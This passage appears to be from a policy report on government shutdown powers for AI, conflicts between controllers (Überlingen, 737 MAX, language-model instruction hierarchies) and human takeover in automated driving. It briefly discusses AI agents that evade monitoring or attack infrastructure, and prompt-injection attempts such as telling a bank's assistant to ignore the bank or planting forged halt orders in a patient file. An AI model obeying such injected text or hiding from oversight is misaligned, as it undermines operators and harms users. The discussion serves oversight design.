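He also says that no authority has the power to stop COMPAS, software that American courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. But the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a challenge to COMPAS in 2016 and allowed its use with some cautions. The court's decision not to stop the software doesn't show that it lacked the power to do so.

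The two models also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. In 60 per cent of incidents, the models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible. $\kappa$ was 0.32, which implies that they would have agreed in about 41 per cent by chance alone. There is no such figure for the distinction between legal and technical gaps. Perez also re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

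The finding that most systems kept running seems more reliable, at least for this database. But the database records things that went wrong, so it probably omits many cases where someone stopped a system in time.

For government powers, the difference between agents and other systems matters more than the overall figure. A government order to stop could have helped against software that was treating people unfairly and that someone could switch off. It would have achieved nothing against most of the agents unless an earlier law had required a means of stopping them. This supports the AI Kill Switch Act's requirement that companies maintain such means more than its provision letting the Secretary give orders, although six software agents are very little evidence.

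### The case for a public shutdown power

An argument for giving governments a general power of this kind needs five premises:

1. The authority can recognise the incident.
2. Companies will not always act in time.
3. The order reaches the right control points.
4. Stopping the system does less harm than letting it continue.
5. The government will not abuse the power.

The first premise is doubtful because authorities mostly learn of incidents from the companies responsible, and often late. An agent can cause damage in an afternoon, but the AI Kill Switch Act gives its developer 15 days to report the incident. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would shorten this deadline to seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages* from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

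Some events also do not fit the legal definitions well. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" with complete systems in mind, but the rules for models use the same definition. Of the four kinds of harm in that definition, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly describe the attack on Hugging Face. Reports may also show nothing wrong if an AI system hides its behaviour from monitoring, which is one of the American bill's triggers.

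But the authority doesn't have to discover the incident itself. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, and a bank or hospital may see a model fail before the provider does. Under the AI Act, a deployer reports a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authority. Perez proposes that the deployer inform both at once, and that credible evidence from a deployer should oblige the authority to investigate and decide by a deadline. Faster reports only help if the authority understands them, and Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena warn in a Lawfare article that Perez cites that American states may lack the expertise to respond to serious incidents. The first premise therefore seems realistic for harm that continues for weeks, but not for harm that is over within hours.

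Companies often act on their own, which counts against the second premise. Of the 241 recorded incidents that someone stopped, 76 were stopped when the company or another private institution withdrew the system, more than by any other mechanism. Agencies stopped 58, courts 41, platforms or cloud providers 34, and built-in technical cut-offs 32. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. A supplier can also act within minutes, without first convincing an official.

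But the premise requires only that companies sometimes fail to act, and the 340 incidents in which someone had a way to stop the system but did not use it suggest that they do. Some of them may have had good reasons, since the study did not assess whether stopping would have done more good than harm. A company that withdraws a popular model loses revenue, while much of the harm from leaving it running falls on others. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that Perez examined set conditions for delaying or withholding a model, but none provides for halting one that is already running.

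The third premise is the weakest because an order to a supplier, like a supplier's own shutdown, reaches only the models that supplier hosts. Officials must therefore first find out who controls the relevant switch, as CSET advises. No law in Perez's survey extends to the chips, the power supply or the servers that run an agent.

Under the AI Act, the duty to act can shift to a party less able to stop the system. For example, a staffing agency can take on this duty by putting its name on a ranking tool that the original firm still runs. The law also does not set out what the companies owe each other when the tool has to stop.

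Perez would require every company whose help is needed to stop an agent to join a plan before the agent goes into use, and would allow emergency orders against cloud companies and other infrastructure operators. This would close much of the gap within one country. Abroad, a government would have to rely on voluntary help, as the response to the Conficker computer worm did from 2008. One participant said its coordinators "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

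Whether stopping does less harm than continuing depends on the case. Let $p$ be the probability that continued operation causes damage $H$, $r$ the share of that damage an intervention would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the intervention to everyone who relies on the system. Intervening is worthwhile if

$$p\,r\,H > C$$

Suppose officials estimate a 5 per cent chance of a billion dollars in damage. A complete shutdown would prevent half of the damage, saving 25 million dollars on average, but would cost customers 40 million. Disabling one of the model's abilities would prevent only a quarter, saving 12.5 million on average, but would cost 5 million. Only the milder measure is worthwhile. If the probability were 10 per cent, both would be worthwhile, but the milder measure would still be better.

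Officials will rarely know these numbers during an emergency, which is a reason to estimate the harm from a shutdown beforehand. The American bill allows milder orders. It requires the Secretary to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an individual order has to be proportionate only to the incident, and the bill does not mention the harm the order would cause. An explicit duty to weigh that harm would be a simple improvement. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to maintain minimum service without AI, which would reduce $C$ for any later order.

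The recent finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic is evidence against the fifth premise, although an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from defence systems under another statute. A government that wanted to punish a supplier could exploit a trigger as vague as an "unintended" goal.

Lieu replies that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The Fable 5 order supports him on one point. Without a shutdown law, officials can still use export controls or procurement law, whose conditions have little to do with the danger. Anthropic itself accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". But the bill would add a power without removing the old ones, so an official who could not meet its conditions could still try export controls.

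The bill's safeguards are also weak once an order is in effect. Perez would have each order state its reasons, set out the conditions for resuming operation, and expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary. The bill contains none of these requirements. It allows an appeal to the D.C. Circuit but sets no deadline for the court to rule. The same court ruled on Anthropic's exclusion more than six months after the designation. A supplier could win such a case long after its customers had moved to another model. Automatic expiry would protect the supplier better because the government would have to justify each extension.

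## Which command prevails when controllers disagree

A second controller can correct the first one's mistakes, but adding one can also make a system less safe than it would be with either controller alone. Two commands that are each safe can be dangerous together. People also lose track of who is in control, or leave a problem alone because they assume a colleague is dealing with it. Aviation has the best-documented examples, because independent investigators reconstruct its accidents second by second.

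### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Lake Constance. The Zurich air traffic controller responsible for both planes noticed too late to keep them the required distance apart. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend.

Seven seconds later, the planes' automatic collision warning systems instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Such a system, called TCAS or ACAS, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. If a collision threatens, the two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the air traffic controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

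Either source of commands would have prevented the collision on its own. According to the German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), the instruction from Zurich would still have prevented it if TCAS had not reacted. The FAA, the US aviation authority, concludes in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* that the planes would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS.

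The pilots had to choose between TCAS and the air traffic controller in Zurich, since neither could move the planes. The Tupolev's copilot objected that TCAS said "climb", and the commander answered that air traffic control was guiding them down. TCAS had no information about the controller's spoken instruction, and the controller received no automatic report of TCAS's orders. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after TCAS ordered it, but other transmissions drowned out the message. The controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem, and turned to a third plane.

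Both crews were following their own procedures, but only the Boeing's crew had learnt the principle on which TCAS was designed, that pilots always follow its orders. The Boeing operator's manual prohibited manoeuvring against such an order. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control's instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, and the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, left the choice to the pilots' judgement.

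Several other people might have prevented the accident. A second air traffic controller was resting, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar and telephones that night. Two specialists assigned to them were qualified to help, but BFU found that the specialists assumed they were not responsible. The assistants in the control room avoided judging operational decisions because some air traffic controllers saw such judgments as overstepping. A colleague in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on his screen but could not get through by phone. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate with Zurich first.

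ICAO changed its rules from November 2003, and the version in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow TCAS even when air traffic control instructs otherwise. Once the pilots report a TCAS order, the controller may not try to change the plane's path until they report that the conflict is over. The controller becomes responsible again for keeping the planes apart only after exchanging messages with the pilots about the plane's return to its cleared route. Until TCAS gives an order, pilots must obey air traffic control, as *ACAS Bulletin 22* stresses.

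The engineers also changed TCAS, which could already reverse its orders during an encounter, but only if the planes' altitudes differed by more than 100 feet in the new direction. At Überlingen, the two planes were descending at almost the same altitude. A new version, published in 2008, allows reversals in more such situations.

People don't always follow a written rule. According to an ICAO advisory, some pilots ignore TCAS or do the opposite of what it orders. Learmount describes a similar near miss in which a Boeing 767's pilot climbed on instruction from the ground despite a TCAS command to descend. The other plane was also climbing, in response to a TCAS command, and the two passed 400 feet apart vertically.

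### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX, the pilots and an automatic function called MCAS both controlled the horizontal stabiliser, whose angle pushes the nose up or down. MCAS was supposed to lower the nose when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor was wrong by 21 degrees on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with the electric trim switch on his control column. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This cycle repeated more than twenty times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian investigators KNKT, MCAS relied on this one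 sensor, and the existence of MCAS had not been disclosed.

The pilots could override MCAS in two ways. Their trim switch overrode it for as long as they pressed it, and two cut-out switches could disconnect it for the rest of the flight. The previous crew had met the same fault in the same plane, used the cut-out switches and landed safely, but did not mention using them in their fault report. The next crew faced several alarms at once, had no information about MCAS in their manual or training, and did not recognise that the cut-out switches would solve the problem.

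In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, and all 157 people on board died. Boeing had by then told airlines how to disconnect MCAS, but knowing the procedure was not enough, because it also disconnected the electric trim, the pilots' best means of correcting what MCAS had done. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report indicates that the crew used the cut-out switches. They could not move the stabiliser by hand at that speed. They then apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

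In 2019, Boeing announced that MCAS would act only if both of the plane's sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Its effect would be limited so that pilots could overcome it with the control column. Boeing was also updating its manuals and training. American authorities let the plane fly again in November 2020.

### Rules for settling a conflict

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to monitor sixty patients' heart rate and breathing and alert the nurses when someone gets worse. The system runs on the hospital's servers, but the contract lets the model's supplier order it to halt. At two in the morning, the supplier discovers that a recent update may suppress some alerts for heart patients, and it orders a halt. Only three nurses are on duty, and the hospital's night manager orders the system to continue.

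**A fixed order of priority** settles the disagreement immediately. If the supplier ranks higher, the system stops and sixty patients lose their monitoring, whereas if the hospital does, it keeps running and may miss a heart attack. Neither order is clearly right, because the supplier knows about the fault and the hospital about the patients. As with TCAS, the order can depend on the situation. The hospital could decide in normal operation, and the supplier could prevail once it declares a danger from an agreed list. Everyone involved has to know when the order changes.

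**Exclusive holding**, which programmers call a lock, means that whoever takes over a control point keeps it until they release it. In the 737 MAX, a lock would have kept MCAS from moving the stabiliser again until the pilots allowed it. In the hospital, the night manager could lock the halt function and make the supplier's command wait. But if her computer then crashed, the command might wait forever. A lock can therefore be set to expire unless its holder renews it, say every ten minutes. It is safer still to let nobody lock a halt function unless stopping is dangerous, as it is in the hospital.

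**Confirmation by both sides** prevents a gap in which each thinks the other is in control. ISO/IEC TS 8200 notes that taking over control points can include a confirmation of the transfer. The hospital's system would then halt only after a nurse had confirmed that she was watching the patients. If nobody answered, the faulty system would keep running. Adding more confirmations doesn't solve this, since whoever sends the last message can't know whether it arrived. The designer therefore has to decide who has control when no confirmation arrives. Usually the old controller should keep it until the confirmation arrives, but that is a bad choice if the old controller is the source of the danger.

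**All-or-nothing transfers** deal with interruptions halfway through. If the old controller releases a control point before the new one takes it over, nobody is in control for a moment, and if the new controller takes it over first, both are. ISO/IEC defines an atomic operation as one that is guaranteed to be either performed or not performed. It defines a transaction as a set of related operations with four properties, which have these meanings when applied to a transfer:

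- Atomicity: either every step takes effect or none does.
- Consistency: the transfer leaves the system in a permitted state, for instance with exactly one party responsible for each patient.
- Isolation: no other command can act on a half-finished transfer.
- Durability: a completed transfer survives a crash or a restart.

A computer can switch sixty patients to another program in this way, but three nurses can't take over sixty patients at once, so a transfer that has to cover all of them may never finish. The hospital could instead transfer each patient in a separate transaction, starting with the heart patients. If the process is interrupted after the twentieth patient, the system still monitors the other forty.

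A common rule for factory machines lets any worker press the red button to stop a machine, but only a supervisor with a key can restart it. Under this rule, the supplier could halt the hospital's system even if the night manager objected, and both might have to agree before a restart. The rule assumes that stopping is safer than continuing, as it is with a saw. In the hospital, that holds only if a safe replacement takes over when the system halts.

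**Two-person approval** guards against a mistaken or malicious command. Suppose each of two people orders a stop in 90 per cent of real emergencies and in 5 per cent of false alarms, independently of the other. Let $p$ and $q$ be these two probabilities:

| Who can stop the system | Real emergencies stopped | False alarms that stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Either person alone | $1-(1-p)^2 = 99\%$ | $1-(1-q)^2 \approx 10\%$ |
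| Only both together | $p^2 = 81\%$ | $q^2 \approx 0.3\%$ |

Requiring both the supplier and the night manager to approve a stop would let either one veto it, so the system would keep running if they disagreed. Requiring two approvals makes more sense for a restart, where delay usually does less harm. The calculation also overstates the benefit of letting either person stop the system, because people don't act independently. At Überlingen, the presence of others seems to have made each person less likely to intervene, which would lower $p$ in the table.

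**Authentication** establishes who sent a command, and all the other rules for remote commands depend on it. Someone who could forge the supplier's halt order could leave the whole ward without monitoring. The supplier can sign the order with a key that only it holds, and the hospital's system can check the signature. The order should also contain the time and the name of the system it applies to, so that nobody can reuse last month's order or send one meant for another hospital. Honest senders can also send a command to the wrong recipient. In a near miss over Japan in 2001, an air traffic controller mixed up two flight numbers and told the wrong plane to descend, according to the FAA.

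A valid signature proves who sent a stop command, but the system must still check whether that sender is allowed to stop it. An emergency stop button on a locked ward needs no password, because the door already limits who can reach the button and entering a password would delay the stop.

For this hospital, a combination seems best. The supplier could halt the system with a signed order, but only for a listed danger. The night manager could delay the halt by at most twenty minutes while the nurses took over the heart patients and called in colleagues for the rest. After that, the system would halt even if she objected, and a restart would need both parties. The two sides would have to agree on the twenty-minute compromise in advance. That delay would be too long if the fault were killing patients rather than hiding alerts.

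### The order of authority inside a language model

A language model receives text instructions from several parties, and these instructions can conflict. A bank may tell its assistant to discuss only banking, and a customer may then tell it to ignore the bank. Developers therefore train their models to give some instructions priority over others.

OpenAI publishes its order of precedence in the Model Spec. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI's rules come first, and no one else can change some of them. The instructions of the business that builds a product on the model come next, followed by those of the user. Default guidelines, such as those on tone, rank below these, and businesses and users can change them. Text that the model finds in a web page, a file or a tool's output has no authority by default, even if phrased as a command.

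Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly ranks Anthropic first, then businesses, then users, but Anthropic says the order is not strict. A business can restrict what Claude does for users, but can't turn Claude against them. For example, Claude should still point a user to emergency services when a life is at risk. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse if Anthropic itself asks for something seriously unethical, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

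Models follow such orders more reliably than they used to, but not always. In IHEval, a test from early 2025 with 3,538 examples, the best open-weight model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that additional training had raised the average score of GPT-5 mini, a small model, from 84 to 94 per cent across sixteen tests. If an attacker succeeds in 6 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is

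$$1 - 0.94^{20} \approx 71\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this.

The order of authority is therefore a trained preference, which makes some outputs more likely than others. An enforced permission, by contrast, is a check in a separate program that the model can't change. If a payment company rejects every refund above 50 euros, a customer who persuades the shop's agent to refund 500 gets no refund. The check can also fail, through a programming error or a stolen key, but persuasive wording does not get around it.

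Permissions cover only what someone thought to specify. No simple check can determine whether a question about a late salary payment still counts as banking, but a trained model can usually make a sensible guess. Developers need trained preferences for conflicts that depend on meaning, and should use permissions wherever a single wrong decision would be serious and a program can check the rule.

Stopping the hospital's system belongs in the second group. If the halt order reached the model as text, a visitor might get a forged order into a patient's file, and the model might occasionally follow it. The model might also ignore a genuine order because it had learnt to reject messages presented as coming from its supplier. The order should instead go to the program that runs the model, which can check the order's signature and stop the model regardless of its output.

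## Handing control to a person in time

Anyone who has to take over from an AI system must notice the request, work out what is happening and act. The time budget runs from the first sign that someone needs to intervene until intervention would come too late. The best evidence on how people use this time comes from automated driving, where researchers have run more than a hundred experiments and regulators have written limits in seconds into law.

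The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car doesn't need anyone to take over as long as it stays within the area and conditions its maker designed it for. Handing over in time is hardest at level 3, because the driver may have stopped paying attention and still has to take control within seconds.

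### Ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without input from the driver. The original text limited them to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safe place to stop. When the system reaches its limits, it must follow a fixed sequence.

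| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or both; switches off films and other entertainment on its own displays; keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds one the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a standstill |
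| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays put until someone drives it by hand |

At a constant speed $v$, the car covers a distance of $vt$ during a transition of $t$ seconds. In ten seconds that is about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If nobody responds, the car also needs room to stop. The regulation tells it to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², so the total distance is at least

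$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With $a = 4$ m/s², this gives about 201 metres at 60 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. For an event known in advance, such as the exit the car has to take, the car must request a takeover at least this far ahead so that it can stop before getting there.

Unexpected events leave less time for a takeover. If a lorry dropped its load 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car would reach it in about four seconds, too soon for most people to put down a book and steer around it. The regulation requires the car to request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, but also to keep driving in the meantime and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. Full braking on a dry road would stop the car in about 80 metres. The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to take over, and it remains responsible for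 avoiding a crash during that time.

This protection is weakest after a severe failure, for instance of an essential control unit. The car may then start the manoeuvre immediately and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, so the driver may have to help when there is least time to do so.

### How the car recognises a driver

Pressing the brake slows the car and triggers a request to take over, but the system stays on until the driver also holds the steering wheel. During a request, she can take over by gripping the wheel if the car confirms that she is attentive. She passes this check if she is looking at the mirrors or mainly at the road ahead, or has turned her head towards the driving task. She can also take over by steering against the system with enough force or by using the off switch.

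Once the system is off, the car must not switch to a lower level of automation that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This prevents a driver from believing that the car is still steering when it isn't. Emergency braking remains available.

Under the regulation, the driver's input normally overrides the system. But the system may weaken or suppress that input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, and it may delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre is over. Otherwise, a driver who wakes suddenly and jerks the wheel towards the next lane might cause an accident.

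The car also has to check beforehand whether the driver could respond. It requests a takeover if the driver has left the seat for more than a second or unbuckled the belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver at once and requests a takeover within another 15 seconds.

If a driver loses consciousness just after both signs have registered, the slowest permitted system would take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 seconds and then wait at least another 10 before it began to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car travelling at 130 km/h covers about two kilometres. This delay is tolerable only because the car can still drive itself. An equally slow check would be useless in a level 2 car, which needs its driver the whole time.

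### The newer UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems, including cars with no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Draft Regulation No. 185, the part for countries that approve car models before sale, is not yet in force as of December 2026. Governments have six months from 30 July to object, according to a United Nations notice (2026), and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do.

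The new rules distinguish driving features that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to take over, from features that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the car must check that this user is ready and bring itself into a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody responds.

They also rely less on fixed pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) documents a March 2026 meeting at which one of the chairs of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on monitoring cars in use and on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. An authority can easily test a ten-second limit, but the limit is the same whether the driver is gazing out of the window or has a laptop on her knees. A safety case can take that difference into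 account, though an authority then has to judge whether the manufacturer's evidence is sound.

The drafters are still defining when a user counts as ready to take control. A proposal from April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), divides the places the user should look into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Some features and situations would require a look at only one zone, while others would require several. This would be stricter than Regulation No. 157, under which a look in the mirror can count as attention. The guidance that explains such details is also a draft, and a vote on it is expected in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

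### How long drivers take

Most researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first clear action. A common threshold is turning the steering wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. The experiments usually use a simulator, where a stationary car or roadworks appear while the participant is reading or playing a game.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were faster if the request came as a sound or vibration, or if they had already taken over in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

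The finding about phones points to a gap in Regulation No. 157, because a car can switch off a film on its own display but can't stop the driver from using a phone.

Drivers also took over faster when the situation was more urgent. The measured time therefore depends partly on how urgent they think the situation is, so a short average from urgent scenarios doesn't show how long people need to take over well. Relaxed scenarios can produce times longer than people need. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver might have been quicker in an emergency, but after 25.7 seconds a car following Regulation No. 157 could already have been braking.

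Simulators may also exaggerate takeover times. Later studies on real roads have found faster responses than in simulators, and people became quicker over several rides. This is encouraging for someone who commutes with the system every day, but less relevant to someone who gets one takeover request a year.

An average of 2.7 seconds seems to leave plenty of room within ten. But a manufacturer has to worry about the drivers who take longer than the time available, and an average hides them. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for reaction times in which a few people are much slower than the rest. If $m$ is the median time and $\sigma$ measures the spread, the share of drivers who need longer than a time budget $b$ is

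$$P(T > b) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln b - \ln m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a median of three seconds and $\sigma = 0.5$, about 8 drivers in 1,000 take longer than ten seconds. If the median stays the same and $\sigma$ rises to 0.8, the number is about 66. Half the drivers are just as fast as before, but eight times as many are too late.

Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread of drivers' takeover times tend to rise together. Anything that slows drivers down, such as holding a phone, therefore probably adds more late responses than you would expect from the change in the average alone.

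### Hands on the wheel and knowing what is going on

A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know that a motorcycle is overtaking her. Researchers usually stop measuring takeover time before they can tell whether she has understood the situation.

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving on Public Roads* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2023) measured where drivers look when they are asked to take over. Thirty people rode in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. When the request came, they first looked away from the road to the instruments, presumably to find out what the request was. Their attention to the road ahead took more than 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving.

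Drivers also come to understand a traffic scene in stages. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people videos of traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene. People needed roughly 7 to 12 seconds to place the surrounding cars and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. So a driver who takes over after ten seconds may know that a car is behind her but not how fast it is approaching. This was a laboratory task, and although a driver needs a complete picture to change lanes, she may not need one to stay in her lane.

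Given all this, the attentiveness check in Regulation No. 157 seems lenient. It can establish that the driver is holding the wheel and facing the right way, but no camera can establish that she has noticed the motorcycle. A longer transition would help, since the car keeps driving in the meantime, but the car would have to detect earlier that it is reaching its limits. This is easy for a planned exit, but for fog or a missing lane marking it depends on the sensors' range.

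### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this problem is so hard to solve. *Ironies of Automation* dealt mainly with industrial plants, where a few operators watched largely automatic processes. She argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, yet leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the difficult ones.

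The operator must take over when the automation fails, which is when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Yet people lose manual skills they don't use, and they learn to handle unusual situations by controlling the process regularly and seeing the results. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process because she hasn't been running it. She can't rely on watching closely either, since people are bad at staying alert for long when almost nothing happens. Better automation makes these problems worse because failures become rarer, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

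Level 3 driving removes one of these difficulties, because the driver doesn't have to watch for failures. But she is also allowed to look at something else, so she knows even less about the traffic around her when she has to take over. Losing driving skills is a slower problem. Someone who drives to work by hand every morning will keep her skills, but a person who has let the car do nearly all the driving for ten years may have to take over on an icy bend with weakened skills.

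Interface design can partly address late takeovers by continuously showing drivers how well the car estimates it can drive itself. Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 people ride through snow in a simulator and gave some of them such a display. Those who saw it took over faster when they had to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. The display gives drivers some of the information they need before they have to take over. It works only if the car can detect its own uncertainty, which it doesn't do in some dangerous failures.

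Herrmann starts from the same difficulty as Bainbridge but concludes that people should not have to watch automation in detail. Instead, an interface should suggest possible steps and let them start and end an intervention quickly. This suits a self-parking car, which can wait while its owner thinks, but on a motorway, reading a suggestion uses up part of the ten seconds the driver has to take over.

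The other approach is to monitor drivers and warn them when their attention drifts. Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, using a car that drove very reliably on a test track but still needed supervision. Reminders kept the 76 drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but when an obstacle appeared at the end that the car did not avoid, 21 of them (28%) drove into it while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it.

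Both measures are worth having, but neither disproves Bainbridge's argument. The stronger reply is to make a late takeover less dangerous, as Regulation No. 157 does by requiring the car to stop by itself. Level 4 systems go further and need no driver.

### Advising a driverless car or driving it

Driverless taxis still need people occasionally, but these people sit in an office and do two quite different kinds of work.

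With remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time while watching video from the car. The German company Vay delivers rental cars to customers this way. This is a full takeover, since the remote driver holds the control points. With remote assistance, the car keeps control and sends the person a question, such as whether it may go around a parked van. The person answers or suggests a path, and the car carries out the manoeuvre and can still stop for a cyclist the person didn't see.

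Delay matters far more for remote driving than for advising a stationary car, where half a second makes almost no difference. Herrmann notes that someone parking by hand checks and corrects the car's movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds. If the video and the returning command each take a quarter of a second to arrive, a car at 50 km/h moves about seven metres before it reacts to what the remote driver has seen, not counting her reaction time.

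A lost connection is also more dangerous with remote driving than with remote advice, because a car that loses its remote driver at speed must immediately bring itself to a stop. If the connection to an adviser drops, the car can wait where it is, which is safe for its passengers but may block an ambulance.

Remote advice can still be wrong. According to preliminary findings by US accident investigators, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin prompted a remote worker in Michigan in January 2026 to say whether a vehicle was a school bus with its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus while its signals were on. The taxi had kept control throughout but relied on the worker's judgement about the bus.

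Regulators are beginning to treat remote help as part of a car's safety. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British proposal from April 2026 on how cars under the new UN rules should respond when police and other road safety agents tell them to pull over or avoid a road. A car with a fallback user could hand control to that person. For a car without one, the manufacturer could rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive.

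In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo said that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Roughly half worked in the Philippines. The typical one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo stressed that the assistants advise the cars and do not drive them. These delays would seriously hamper remote driving but are unimportant for answering questions. Waymo and its competitors refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders can't calculate how busy the assistants are.

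### When every car asks at once

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each needs one minute of help every two hours. That makes 1,000 minutes of work every 120 minutes, which occupies about eight helpers on average. The company needs more than eight because requests sometimes cluster by chance. If the cars request help independently, sixteen helpers are sufficient over 99 per cent of the time.

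If something makes all 1,000 cars ask for help within ten minutes, the company needs 100 helpers to answer them in that time. With sixteen, it handles 160 calls in the first ten minutes, and the last of the other 840 cars waits almost another hour. Doubling the average staff is enough for random peaks in requests, but not for a common cause, which requires twelve times the average.

San Francisco had such an event on 20 December 2025. A substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in the middle of streets, adding to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

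Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote human assistant. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late, and the cars waited. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. It added that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, so most of the driving technology apparently worked.

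Each car was right to ask for help when it was unsure about a junction, and with only a few dozen cars, somebody would have answered within seconds. But the power cut made the junctions harder to handle and left fewer helpers available for each car. It might also have cut off mobile phone masts, in which case extra staff would not have helped.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively and ask for human confirmation less often. This is cheaper than keeping a hundred people on call for outages, but it also removes a human check at junctions where a person might have noticed something the car missed. A company could instead let one assistant confirm that the lights are out across a whole district. That would release hundreds of waiting cars at once, but if the assistant were wrong, the mistake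 would send all of them into the junctions.

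## Bringing a running system to a safe stop

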